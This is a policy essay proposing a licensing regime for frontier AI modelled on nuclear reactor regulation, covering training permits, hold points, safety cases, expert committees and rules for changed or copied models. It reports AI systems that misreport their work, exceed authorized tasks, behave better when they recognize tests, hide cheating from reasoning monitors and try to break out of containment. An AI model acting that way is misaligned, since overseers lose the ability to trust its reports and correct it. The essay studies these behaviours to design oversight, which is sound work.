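Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it gave four pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computation in training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by studying models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

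OpenAI now wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set common limits on AI capability. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that different companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom says outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

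A small error in forecasting general ability can also become a large error in forecasting a dangerous one. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, and the model has to get every step right on the first try. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes 0.95^20, or about 36%, of its attacks. At 99% per step, it completes about 82%. A forecaster who predicted 95% when the true rate was 99% would be off by four percentage points on each step, but would underestimate the attack's success rate by more than half.

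Past trends may also be a poor guide. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how late a developer may recognize a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability during development as well as before deployment. On August 7, when Astra was already in testing, the company determined that the model might have reached this level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it started monitoring all use of Astra with tools only after that determination. The company may have suspected earlier that Astra would be this capable, but it already had the model when it added the safeguard.

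A regulator should therefore grant only permits that would be safe even if the forecast were wrong. Under its siting rule, the AEC assumed a serious accident. A regulator could similarly assume that the model will be much more capable than the developer expects, and require containment that could hold it. The forecast would still help the regulator choose the hold points, and a large forecast error at one of them would be a good reason to pause.

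The difficulty is proving that the containment is strong enough. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, but the next model may find a weakness they missed.

### Safety cases and their critics

A developer could present its evidence at both steps as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it as a way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

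OpenAI endorsed the idea on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

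OpenAI's guidelines resemble parts of a training permit. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

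But all the managers with a veto would work for the company. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. They leave out deployment and pretraining, the expensive earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

Feakins and colleagues think most work on AI safety cases starts too late, because it focuses on showing that a finished model is safe to deploy since tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. An AI developer should likewise consider, before training, whether a new kind of model would hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it. Otherwise, a safety case can become "paper safety," a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company already wanted to do.

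Another critic, Greenblatt, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Their argument supports a review before training, but they object to splitting a safety case into parts, such as one for pretraining. A two-step license could avoid the split by requiring a single safety case that the developer keeps correcting, from the permit application through each hold point to the deployment license.

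A deeper disagreement is whether any safety case could justify building the most advanced systems soon. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, a regulator could not honestly find reasonable assurance for a superintelligent model, and the permit system would work as a ban. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and he opposes a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most advanced systems first.

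### A hypothetical run from application to release

The developer in this illustration, its results and its costs are all imaginary. The developer applies for permission to pretrain a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, which is 200 times the threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic proposed in June, according to The Decoder.

The developer has 200,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second. Pretraining takes 2 × 10^27 ÷ (200,000 × 10^15) = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $1.1 billion. Reinforcement learning takes another 23 days and costs about $220 million.

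The developer predicts from small trial runs that the finished model will complete 35% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, but designs the containment for a model that can complete all of them.

| Stage | Spent on chips | Evidence | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Trial runs only | Forecast, plan to protect the weights, attempts by existing models to break out of containment | Permit; permit for a smaller run; refusal |
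| Hold point at 29 days | $280 million | Tests of the partly trained model, compared with the forecast | Continue; pause and revise the forecast |
| Hold point at 58 days | $560 million | The same tests, and break-out attempts by the new model | Continue; strengthen containment first; end the run |
| Hold point at 116 days, before reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | Proof that monitors notice bad behavior and can stop the run quickly | Continue; continue with fewer tools; end the run |
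| License application at 139 days | $1.3 billion | Tests of the finished model by the developer and outsiders | Full license; limited license; more training; refusal |

The days in the table exclude time spent waiting at hold points.

The regulator grants the permit, and the results at the first hold point match the forecast. At 58 days, the model completes 30% of the simulated attacks, twice what the developer expected at that point. The regulator requires ten more days of break-out tests but doesn't end the run, because the containment plan allows for a much stronger model. If the chips sit idle for all ten days, the delay costs $96 million. The containment holds, and training continues.

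The finished model completes 70% of the attacks, twice the original forecast. Its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with real attacks. But during long tasks, its output sometimes lists checks as done when it skipped them. The regulator allows employees to use the model under monitoring but refuses a general release.

The developer trains the model for three more weeks, then gives it 30,000 long tasks and finds no false claims. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the model makes false claims in fewer than about one in 10,000 tasks like these (3 ÷ 30,000). The regulator grants the license.

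Reactor engineers could never test a shutdown system that many times. But AI tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it, so a regulator would need to look for signs of this. OpenAI's guidelines also call for developers to track it.

OpenAI's pauses suggest that hold points of this length are practical. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones. But these precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity being monitored.

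### GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar."

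The problem came partly from an improvement. The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A forecast of the model's abilities would probably not have revealed the problem. The case is good evidence that tests of a finished model can find serious problems, and that a company will sometimes abandon a planned release because of them.

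The case is weaker evidence that companies can do without a regulator. OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as passing. The Free Press Journal says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not identify them, so readers could not judge how serious the failure was. If OpenAI had decided to release the model anyway, no licensing law would have stopped it. OpenAI was also under unusual public scrutiny after the summer's incidents and already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. A company with no other competitive product might have decided differently.

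A regulator could also use outside testers. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

A developer that was refused a deployment license would still have the model's weights. In November, OpenAI wrote that it held back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that it might still release that model or a revised version. In the meantime, someone could steal the weights. A regulator that refused a license would therefore need to require the developer to protect or delete them.

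### Would money already spent force the regulator's hand?

It should be easier to refuse a finished model than a finished reactor. The $5.5 billion Shoreham plant had no other use. If the regulator refused the hypothetical model, the developer would lose about $1.3 billion of chip time but could use the same chips to train another model. The developer could also try to correct the problem with more training, whereas Shoreham's problem was that the surrounding county was hard to evacuate, which its owner could not change.

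But an AI developer has less time, because its lead over competitors may be short. Suppose the hypothetical model would earn $3 billion, evenly over a six-month lead. A 60-day wait for a license would cost the developer about $1 billion in revenue, nearly as much as it spent on training. The developer would therefore press for a quick decision, and the regulator might give in by shortening its tests.

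Delaying a model out of caution does not necessarily lower a company's share price. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may react differently to a delay that a regulator imposes.

Hold points would relieve some of this pressure by letting the regulator act before the developer has spent most of the money. Ending the hypothetical run at the first hold point would waste $280 million, about a fifth of the cost of refusing the finished model.

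## Could an expert committee and public hearings work for AI?

An expert committee could review AI models much as the ACRS reviews reactors, provided that it started work during training and that its rights to read and publish information were set by law rather than by the developer. A public hearing on each model would add much less. Hearings would be more useful on safety problems that many models share.

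### What gives the ACRS its influence

The ACRS can't stop a reactor. It has influence because the law requires its review, its part-time members come from outside the agency and know about earlier cases, it has access to the company's full technical case, and its letters are public.

The legal requirement matters because a company can weaken a voluntary review. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Safety researchers told NPR that the program OpenAI announced in November fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The evaluators can't read employees' Slack messages, and at least one group needs OpenAI's involvement to have a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist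 yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It may well do so, but no law would stop it from scaling them back.

Independent members would be harder to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. METR, one of them, takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research*. But some of its staff used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has criticized its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

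Money is less of a problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than ten times what the ACRS spends in a year. Not every committee member needs to have trained a frontier model. The committee could include specialists in computer security, biology, statistics and accident investigation, along with people who learned about AI in government. For example, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy have written about how to design an American AI regulator, and one of them is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

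The law could require committee members to sell their shares in AI companies and give up other business with them. Financial ties can create conflicts of interest. For example, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties.

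### How much can outsiders see and publish?

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to having the access of an ACRS member. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

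The worry is reasonable, especially for a committee that reviewed every developer. But ACRS members already see companies' trade secrets, and federal law makes it a crime for government employees to leak them.

Publication is harder. An earlier METR project, separate from the embedded team, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

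Some evidence should stay secret. For example, if testers learn that a model can help design a pathogen, they shouldn't publish the model's instructions. A committee could publish its conclusion and its level of confidence, and give the evidence to the regulator in a confidential appendix. The regulator, not the developer, should decide what goes in the appendix, because the developer has a commercial interest in secrecy.

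Even with redactions, outside reviewers can disagree with a company in public. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). In November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The ACRS, however, advises commissioners who must decide whether to grant a license, while Anthropic decides for itself whether to go ahead.

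Reviewers who see several companies can also notice shared weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, testers spent three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and three weeks in October attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both. But confidentiality limits what reviewers can learn this way. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A permanent government committee could keep all its cases in one secure archive.

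### Can a committee keep up?

The ACRS worked on separate parts of the Kemmerer application for more than a year and still needed more than five weeks for its final review. A committee that first saw an AI model 30 days before release would have less time than that to both learn about the model and judge it. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's evaluators, has a team of six working for four months on a much narrower question.

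The committee should therefore start its review with the application for a training permit. In the hypothetical run described earlier, that would give it more than four months. Members could review the containment plan before training began and send a short letter at each hold point, leaving only the final test results to study. They could skip small updates and concentrate on models with new training methods or unexpectedly large gains in ability.

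Part-time members could make these judgments, but they couldn't run all the tests. They would need a larger full-time technical staff than the ACRS has, and enough computing power to repeat a developer's most important experiments.

### Who reviews AI models now?

No existing reviewer has all the features of the ACRS. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, are government bodies, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. A draft bill from June 2026 would have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

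In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that it had chosen Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for its program. Apollo will study whether models secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside models during training. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests.

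| Reviewer | Who chooses it | What it may see | May it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British government | What developers agree to share | Yes, within its agreements | No |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | What developers agree to share | Yes, within its agreements | No |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | The developer invites METR | Fuller versions of the reports and other internal material | Yes, with redactions | No |
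| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Nearly everything its risk staff see, for METR; less for others | METR can, with redactions; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Yes, with limits that vary by group | No |
| Hassabis's proposed board | Not specified | Frontier models, up to 30 days before release | Not specified | Not at first; yes if review becomes mandatory |

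OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or trade secrets, but it agreed not to withhold anything just because a finding is unfavorable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

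The US government has other ways to stop a release. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The order showed that officials could act quickly, but no expert committee had publicly advised them.

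### Hassabis's board of experts

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Independent experts would hold most seats on the board, and the industry would provide most of the money.

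At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so developers couldn't train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

The Trump administration considered a similar plan that month. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the new regulator would answer to the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such industry bodies. That authority makes the SEC a convenient legal route, but its expertise is in financial markets.

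Industry funding wouldn't necessarily make the board weak, since the NRC also charges the companies it reviews. It would be riskier to let the companies choose the board's members or set its budget. Hassabis's essay doesn't say who would do either, or whether the board would publish its reasons. If developers had to pass the board's tests, it would be a regulator as well as an adviser, and someone else would need to check its work.

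Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei would instead give a federal agency the power to block releases from the start. An ACRS-style committee would fit his plan better, because it could criticize the agency in public while leaving the decision to officials.

### A generic issues list for AI

In 1972, the ACRS began listing unsolved problems shared by many reactors. A committee that reviewed several developers' models could do the same for AI.

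One entry should be models that recognize when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the results of a safety test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also more often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. The training may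 therefore have helped less than the figures suggest.

Test awareness would also weaken the hypothetical developer's evidence that its model made false claims in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If the model recognized 90% of the 30,000 test tasks as tests and behaved better on those, only the other 3,000 would show how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its rate of false claims would then rise to 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. If the model recognized all the tasks as tests, the results would set no upper limit.

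Another entry should be monitoring written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers check these steps for signs of bad behavior. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had affected the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

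Training can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. Apollo's work at OpenAI includes checking whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its safeguards.

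These results don't make monitoring useless, since it still catches some bad behavior. But a developer shouldn't treat clean reasoning as proof that a model is safe. For each issue, the committee could publish a temporary requirement and the evidence needed to close it:

| Issue | Temporary requirement | Evidence that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Models recognize tests | Developers estimate how often this happens and widen their error margins | Models behave the same in tests and in monitored real use |
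| Written reasoning may hide bad behavior | Monitors also check what the model does, and developers avoid training it to hide its plans | Monitors reliably catch planted misbehavior that the reasoning doesn't mention |

### Should releases continue while an issue is open?

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept licensing reactors with unresolved safety issues partly because it could order them to run at lower power. An AI regulator could similarly limit what a model may do while a safety issue remains open. It could also ask whether the developer's safety case would still hold if the issue turned out badly.

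A customer service model that can only read product manuals and answer questions about them could do little damage even if it behaved worse than it did in tests, so the regulator could allow its release. An agent that can change its developer's code and security settings could do much more damage. If the argument for its safety rests on good test results and clean reasoning, both issues undermine that argument, and the regulator should require other protection, such as a person who must approve each important change.

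A complete ban on releases would also slow the research needed to resolve the issues, because developers would learn less about how models behave in real use. But the history of reactor regulation shows the danger of leaving issues open indefinitely. The rule on reactors that fail to shut down came fifteen years after the ACRS's consultant raised the problem. AI developers could release many generations of models in that time. Each issue should therefore have a deadline. If the committee has not agreed by then that the problem is solved, the regulator should tighten the temporary limits.

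### What could a public hearing add?

People who live near a reactor may know things about the site that the reviewers missed. A chatbot's users may live anywhere, so no local population has the same kind of knowledge or an obvious claim to a hearing. If everyone a chatbot might affect could demand a hearing, almost anybody could delay its release.

Some groups do have special knowledge, though. Hospitals, water companies and people who maintain widely used software know which of their systems would be hard to repair after a cyberattack. Former employees may know which tests a developer skipped. A regulator should hear from them, but it could do so once for a whole class of models.

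The best precedent is the AEC's national hearing on emergency cooling, which brought out the doubts of the agency's own experts. A similar hearing on test awareness could question developers and outside researchers about evidence that affects every frontier model. Much of that evidence is already public, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle than at a hearing on one company's unreleased model.

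For individual models, the regulator could publish a summary of each application before training and take written comments for 30 days. Comments at that stage could still change the plan. Waiting 30 days after the final tests instead would use up part of the developer's short lead over competitors.

When the regulator decided whether to grant a deployment license, it could publish its reasons, the committee's letter and any dissent on the same day, leaving out only what would be dangerous or commercially damaging to reveal. It would have to do this for refusals too, to avoid the confusion that the AEC caused by discouraging urban reactors in private.

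Outsiders still couldn't challenge evidence they weren't allowed to see. The regulator could therefore appoint a lawyer and a technical expert to review all the evidence and argue against the developer's case in a closed session. The AEC's hearing examiners tried to do something similar at unopposed hearings, but the lawyer and expert would need to know much more about the technology than the examiners did.

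## Where does licensing break down for models that change and can be copied?

Licensing fails most completely when a model's weights leave the developer's control, because revoking the license doesn't recover the copies. If the developer has kept the weights secure, it can still obey an order to switch the model off. The regulator's main problem is then deciding which changes to the model need another review.

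### What a reactor license assumes

A reactor license covers one machine at one site, run by one responsible company. The machine changes slowly, engineers understand its physics, and the regulator can specify the worst accident it must withstand.

The first assumption causes the least trouble. One review could cover every copy of a model that a developer runs, though there may be thousands, because the copies are identical. Reactor reviewers had a harder job, because few American plants were alike. A closed model also has one responsible company, since the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no single company is responsible for it.

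Remote siting protects the public much less from AI models than it did from reactors. The AEC could keep a large plant away from a city, but a model in a remote data center can help someone attack a hospital on another continent.

The assumptions reactor licensing made about physics and accidents fail more seriously for frontier AI. Engineers could calculate how much radioactive iodine a core contained and how much heat it would produce after shutdown. Developers have no comparable theory of what abilities a training run will produce, and they can't name a worst accident. Reactor reviewers concentrated on a sudden pipe break, which Three Mile Island showed was an imperfect choice, but the fuel in the core at least limited how much radioactive material could escape. Nobody has found such a limit for the damage a model could do.

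### How a model changes after testing

Replacing a pump motor leaves most of a reactor plant as it was. But fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change weights that a model uses for many different tasks, so training meant to improve its answers about tax law might also make it more willing to help with a cyberattack. A new version trained for months could differ much more from the old one than a fine-tuned model does.

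A model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. If a model that could only write text is given tools for running programs and browsing the internet, it can carry out its own instructions instead of relying on a person to do so.

Longer or more expensive reasoning has a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a program on 5% of its attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. It would look fairly harmless in a test that allows one attempt, but the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A user with a bigger budget than the regulator's could therefore use the model to attack programs far more effectively than the test suggested.

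The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists further training, new tools and more computation during use as possible reasons for a developer to update its safety report. It also lists better testing methods, since a model may turn out to be more capable than the original tests suggested even if nobody has changed it.

Under the code, developers should state in advance the foreseeable conditions in which their safety argument would no longer hold. A license could turn those conditions into limits on tools, reasoning time and types of user, much like the technical specifications in a reactor license. The regulator would have to test the model at those limits.

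### What can a regulator do once copies are out?

Copies can spread through theft, publication or imitation. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes. A license could require the developer to limit outgoing traffic, for example to 10 megabits per second, so that the same copy would take about nine days and monitors would have much more time to notice.

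A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them, which is one form of distillation. The new model may be less capable than the original and may lack its safeguards.

What the regulator can achieve by revoking a license depends on who has a working copy:

- If only the developer has the weights, it can switch the model off for every customer at once. This is easier than shutting down a reactor, which still needs cooling afterward.
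- If a thief has them, revocation does nothing about the stolen copy. The regulator can still warn likely victims and tell them what the model can do.
- If the developer has published them, the regulator can stop it and large cloud companies from offering the model to customers. This would reduce casual use, but people with their own computers could keep running and altering their copies.
- If a competitor has imitated the model, revoking the original license doesn't affect the imitation. The regulator would have to act against the competitor separately.

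Publishing weights should therefore require a separate and stricter approval. The developer of a closed model can rely partly on filters and account bans, but a developer that publishes weights should have to show that the risk would be acceptable even after other people had removed the safeguards, added tools and trained the model further.

There are good arguments for open weights. They let outside researchers study the model in detail, let companies use it without sending their data to a supplier, and reduce the control that a few large developers have over the technology. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exempt many free, open-source models from some paperwork, partly because such models contribute to research and innovation. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk," which are presumed to include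 any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Refusing to license a closed model also achieves less if an equally capable open one will soon be available. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. The lag may have changed since, and it may differ between dangerous abilities and general ones. If it is still about three months, restricting only closed models would give hospitals and software companies a few months to fix their weaknesses but wouldn't keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long.

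Compute thresholds can miss models trained to imitate other models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the parent model that produced it. Someone could distill a model trained with 2.4 × 10^27 operations into one whose counted total is only 5 × 10^24, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, but it would first have to learn that the model was unusually capable.

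### Can reviews keep up?

The NRC took two years to review the Kemmerer construction permit and ten months for Hermes 2, a near copy of an earlier reactor. A leading AI model may keep its lead for only a few weeks. If it leads for six weeks, a review as long as Kemmerer's would take about 17 times that long. Even a step as short as the ACRS's final 39 days of work on Kemmerer would take up nearly all six weeks.

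The number of reviews would also be a problem. If five developers each released a major model every two months, the regulator would receive 30 applications a year. The AEC never issued more than 23 construction permits in a year.

Reviewing only what has changed would save time. Under the EU code, developers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, and they can do less work on a model that is similar to a safe model, or safer than it. This is reasonable for small updates but riskier for a model that scores about the same as the old one on familiar tests but was trained in a new way. Developers would also have an incentive to describe every model as a small update.

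### Which changes should need new approval?

Three existing systems handle this problem differently. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) requires a reactor owner to get approval for a change only if it alters the technical specifications or fails one of eight safety tests.

An AI version of the rule for reactor changes could require approval for any change that gave the model a new way to cause serious harm, weakened a safeguard, raised a dangerous ability above a set level, or replaced a test on which the license relied. This would usefully focus on danger rather than the size of the change. But an AI developer would usually have to test the changed model to find out whether it needed approval, whereas a reactor owner can often work out the effect of a new motor from drawings.

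Small changes can also add up. Under Section 50.59, a reactor operator compares each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier changes. If an AI developer did the same, and each of twelve updates raised a model's success rate at cyberattacks by 5% of its previous value, each comparison would show only a 5% increase, but the total increase would be about 80%. The developer should therefore also compare each update with the version the regulator originally approved.

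The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies get some changes to medical devices approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the company describes its planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, the company has to assess those effects individually and together. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes without a new application for each one. Congress put this arrangement into law in 2022.

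Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans, and it wants to retrain the software every three months. Its plan might require each new version to detect at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans the company never used for training. The company can release a version to hospitals if it meets this and the plan's other requirements. If the company wants the software to detect tumors as well, it needs to submit a new application, because a plan can't extend the software beyond its intended use.

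The plans can even cover software that updates itself, according to an earlier edition of the guidance (FDA, 2024). But *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA wants each plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes. That limit works for a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer can't list unexpected abilities in advance. A preapproved plan would be most useful for routine updates, such as correcting factual errors or teaching the model to refuse a new type of dangerous request.

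The EU treats changes by the original developer differently from changes by others. Under the Commission's guidelines, all the developer's work on a model after the main training run starts counts as part of the same model, and the developer must keep assessing its risks. An outside company takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly, which as a rough guide means using more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

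This threshold is easy to apply and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, leaves out most fine-tuning. That spares small companies paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of danger. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^27 operations, the threshold is 8 × 10^26. At the prices in the earlier hypothetical run, an outside company could spend about $440 million on chip time before reaching it. If the company couldn't find out or estimate how much computation the original model used, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24, about 240 times lower. The Commission calls computation an imperfect measure and says it may change its approach.

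### One model after three changes

Suppose that model is closed and has a license to answer customers' questions. Its developer has an approved plan for monthly updates to its factual knowledge. Three changes follow:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model on new tax rules. The model passes every test in the plan, and its dangerous abilities stay the same.
2. The developer lets it run programs on customers' computers and reason for ten times as long.
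3. The developer supplies the weights to another company, which fine-tunes the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This takes 10^22 operations and costs about $5,600.

| Change | Rule like 50.59 | Plan like the FDA's | EU one-third threshold | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax update | No approval; developer keeps a record | No new application | Doesn't apply to the developer's own changes | No new report unless the case for safety weakens |
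| Programs and longer reasoning | Approval needed, because new kinds of accident are possible | New application, because the plan doesn't cover it | Doesn't apply | New assessment and report before release, but no approval |
| Refusals removed | Approval needed, if the rule covers the second company | The developer's plan doesn't authorize it | Far below the threshold | Developer may have to update its report if it learns of the change |

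The last change takes the least compute of the three that should worry a regulator, and the EU threshold is 80,000 times too high to catch it. A rule like 50.59 would catch it only if everyone who received the weights needed a license or the original developer remained responsible for the weights.

A regulator could combine the approaches. The regulator would approve routine updates in advance, and developers would ask for approval of any change that created a new danger or weakened a safeguard. A large amount of extra training would trigger a review whatever the developer thought of the risk. Inspectors would still have to check developers' records, because developers would usually be the first to classify a change.

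### Licensing the developer

If the regulator licensed the developer, the company would not need a new application for each model. The regulator could examine the company's security, test methods, staff and incident reporting, then let it release models under agreed procedures. This approach resembles the federal charter that some Democrats prefer. It would suit a company that changes its models often, and it would cover internal use that a release license might miss.

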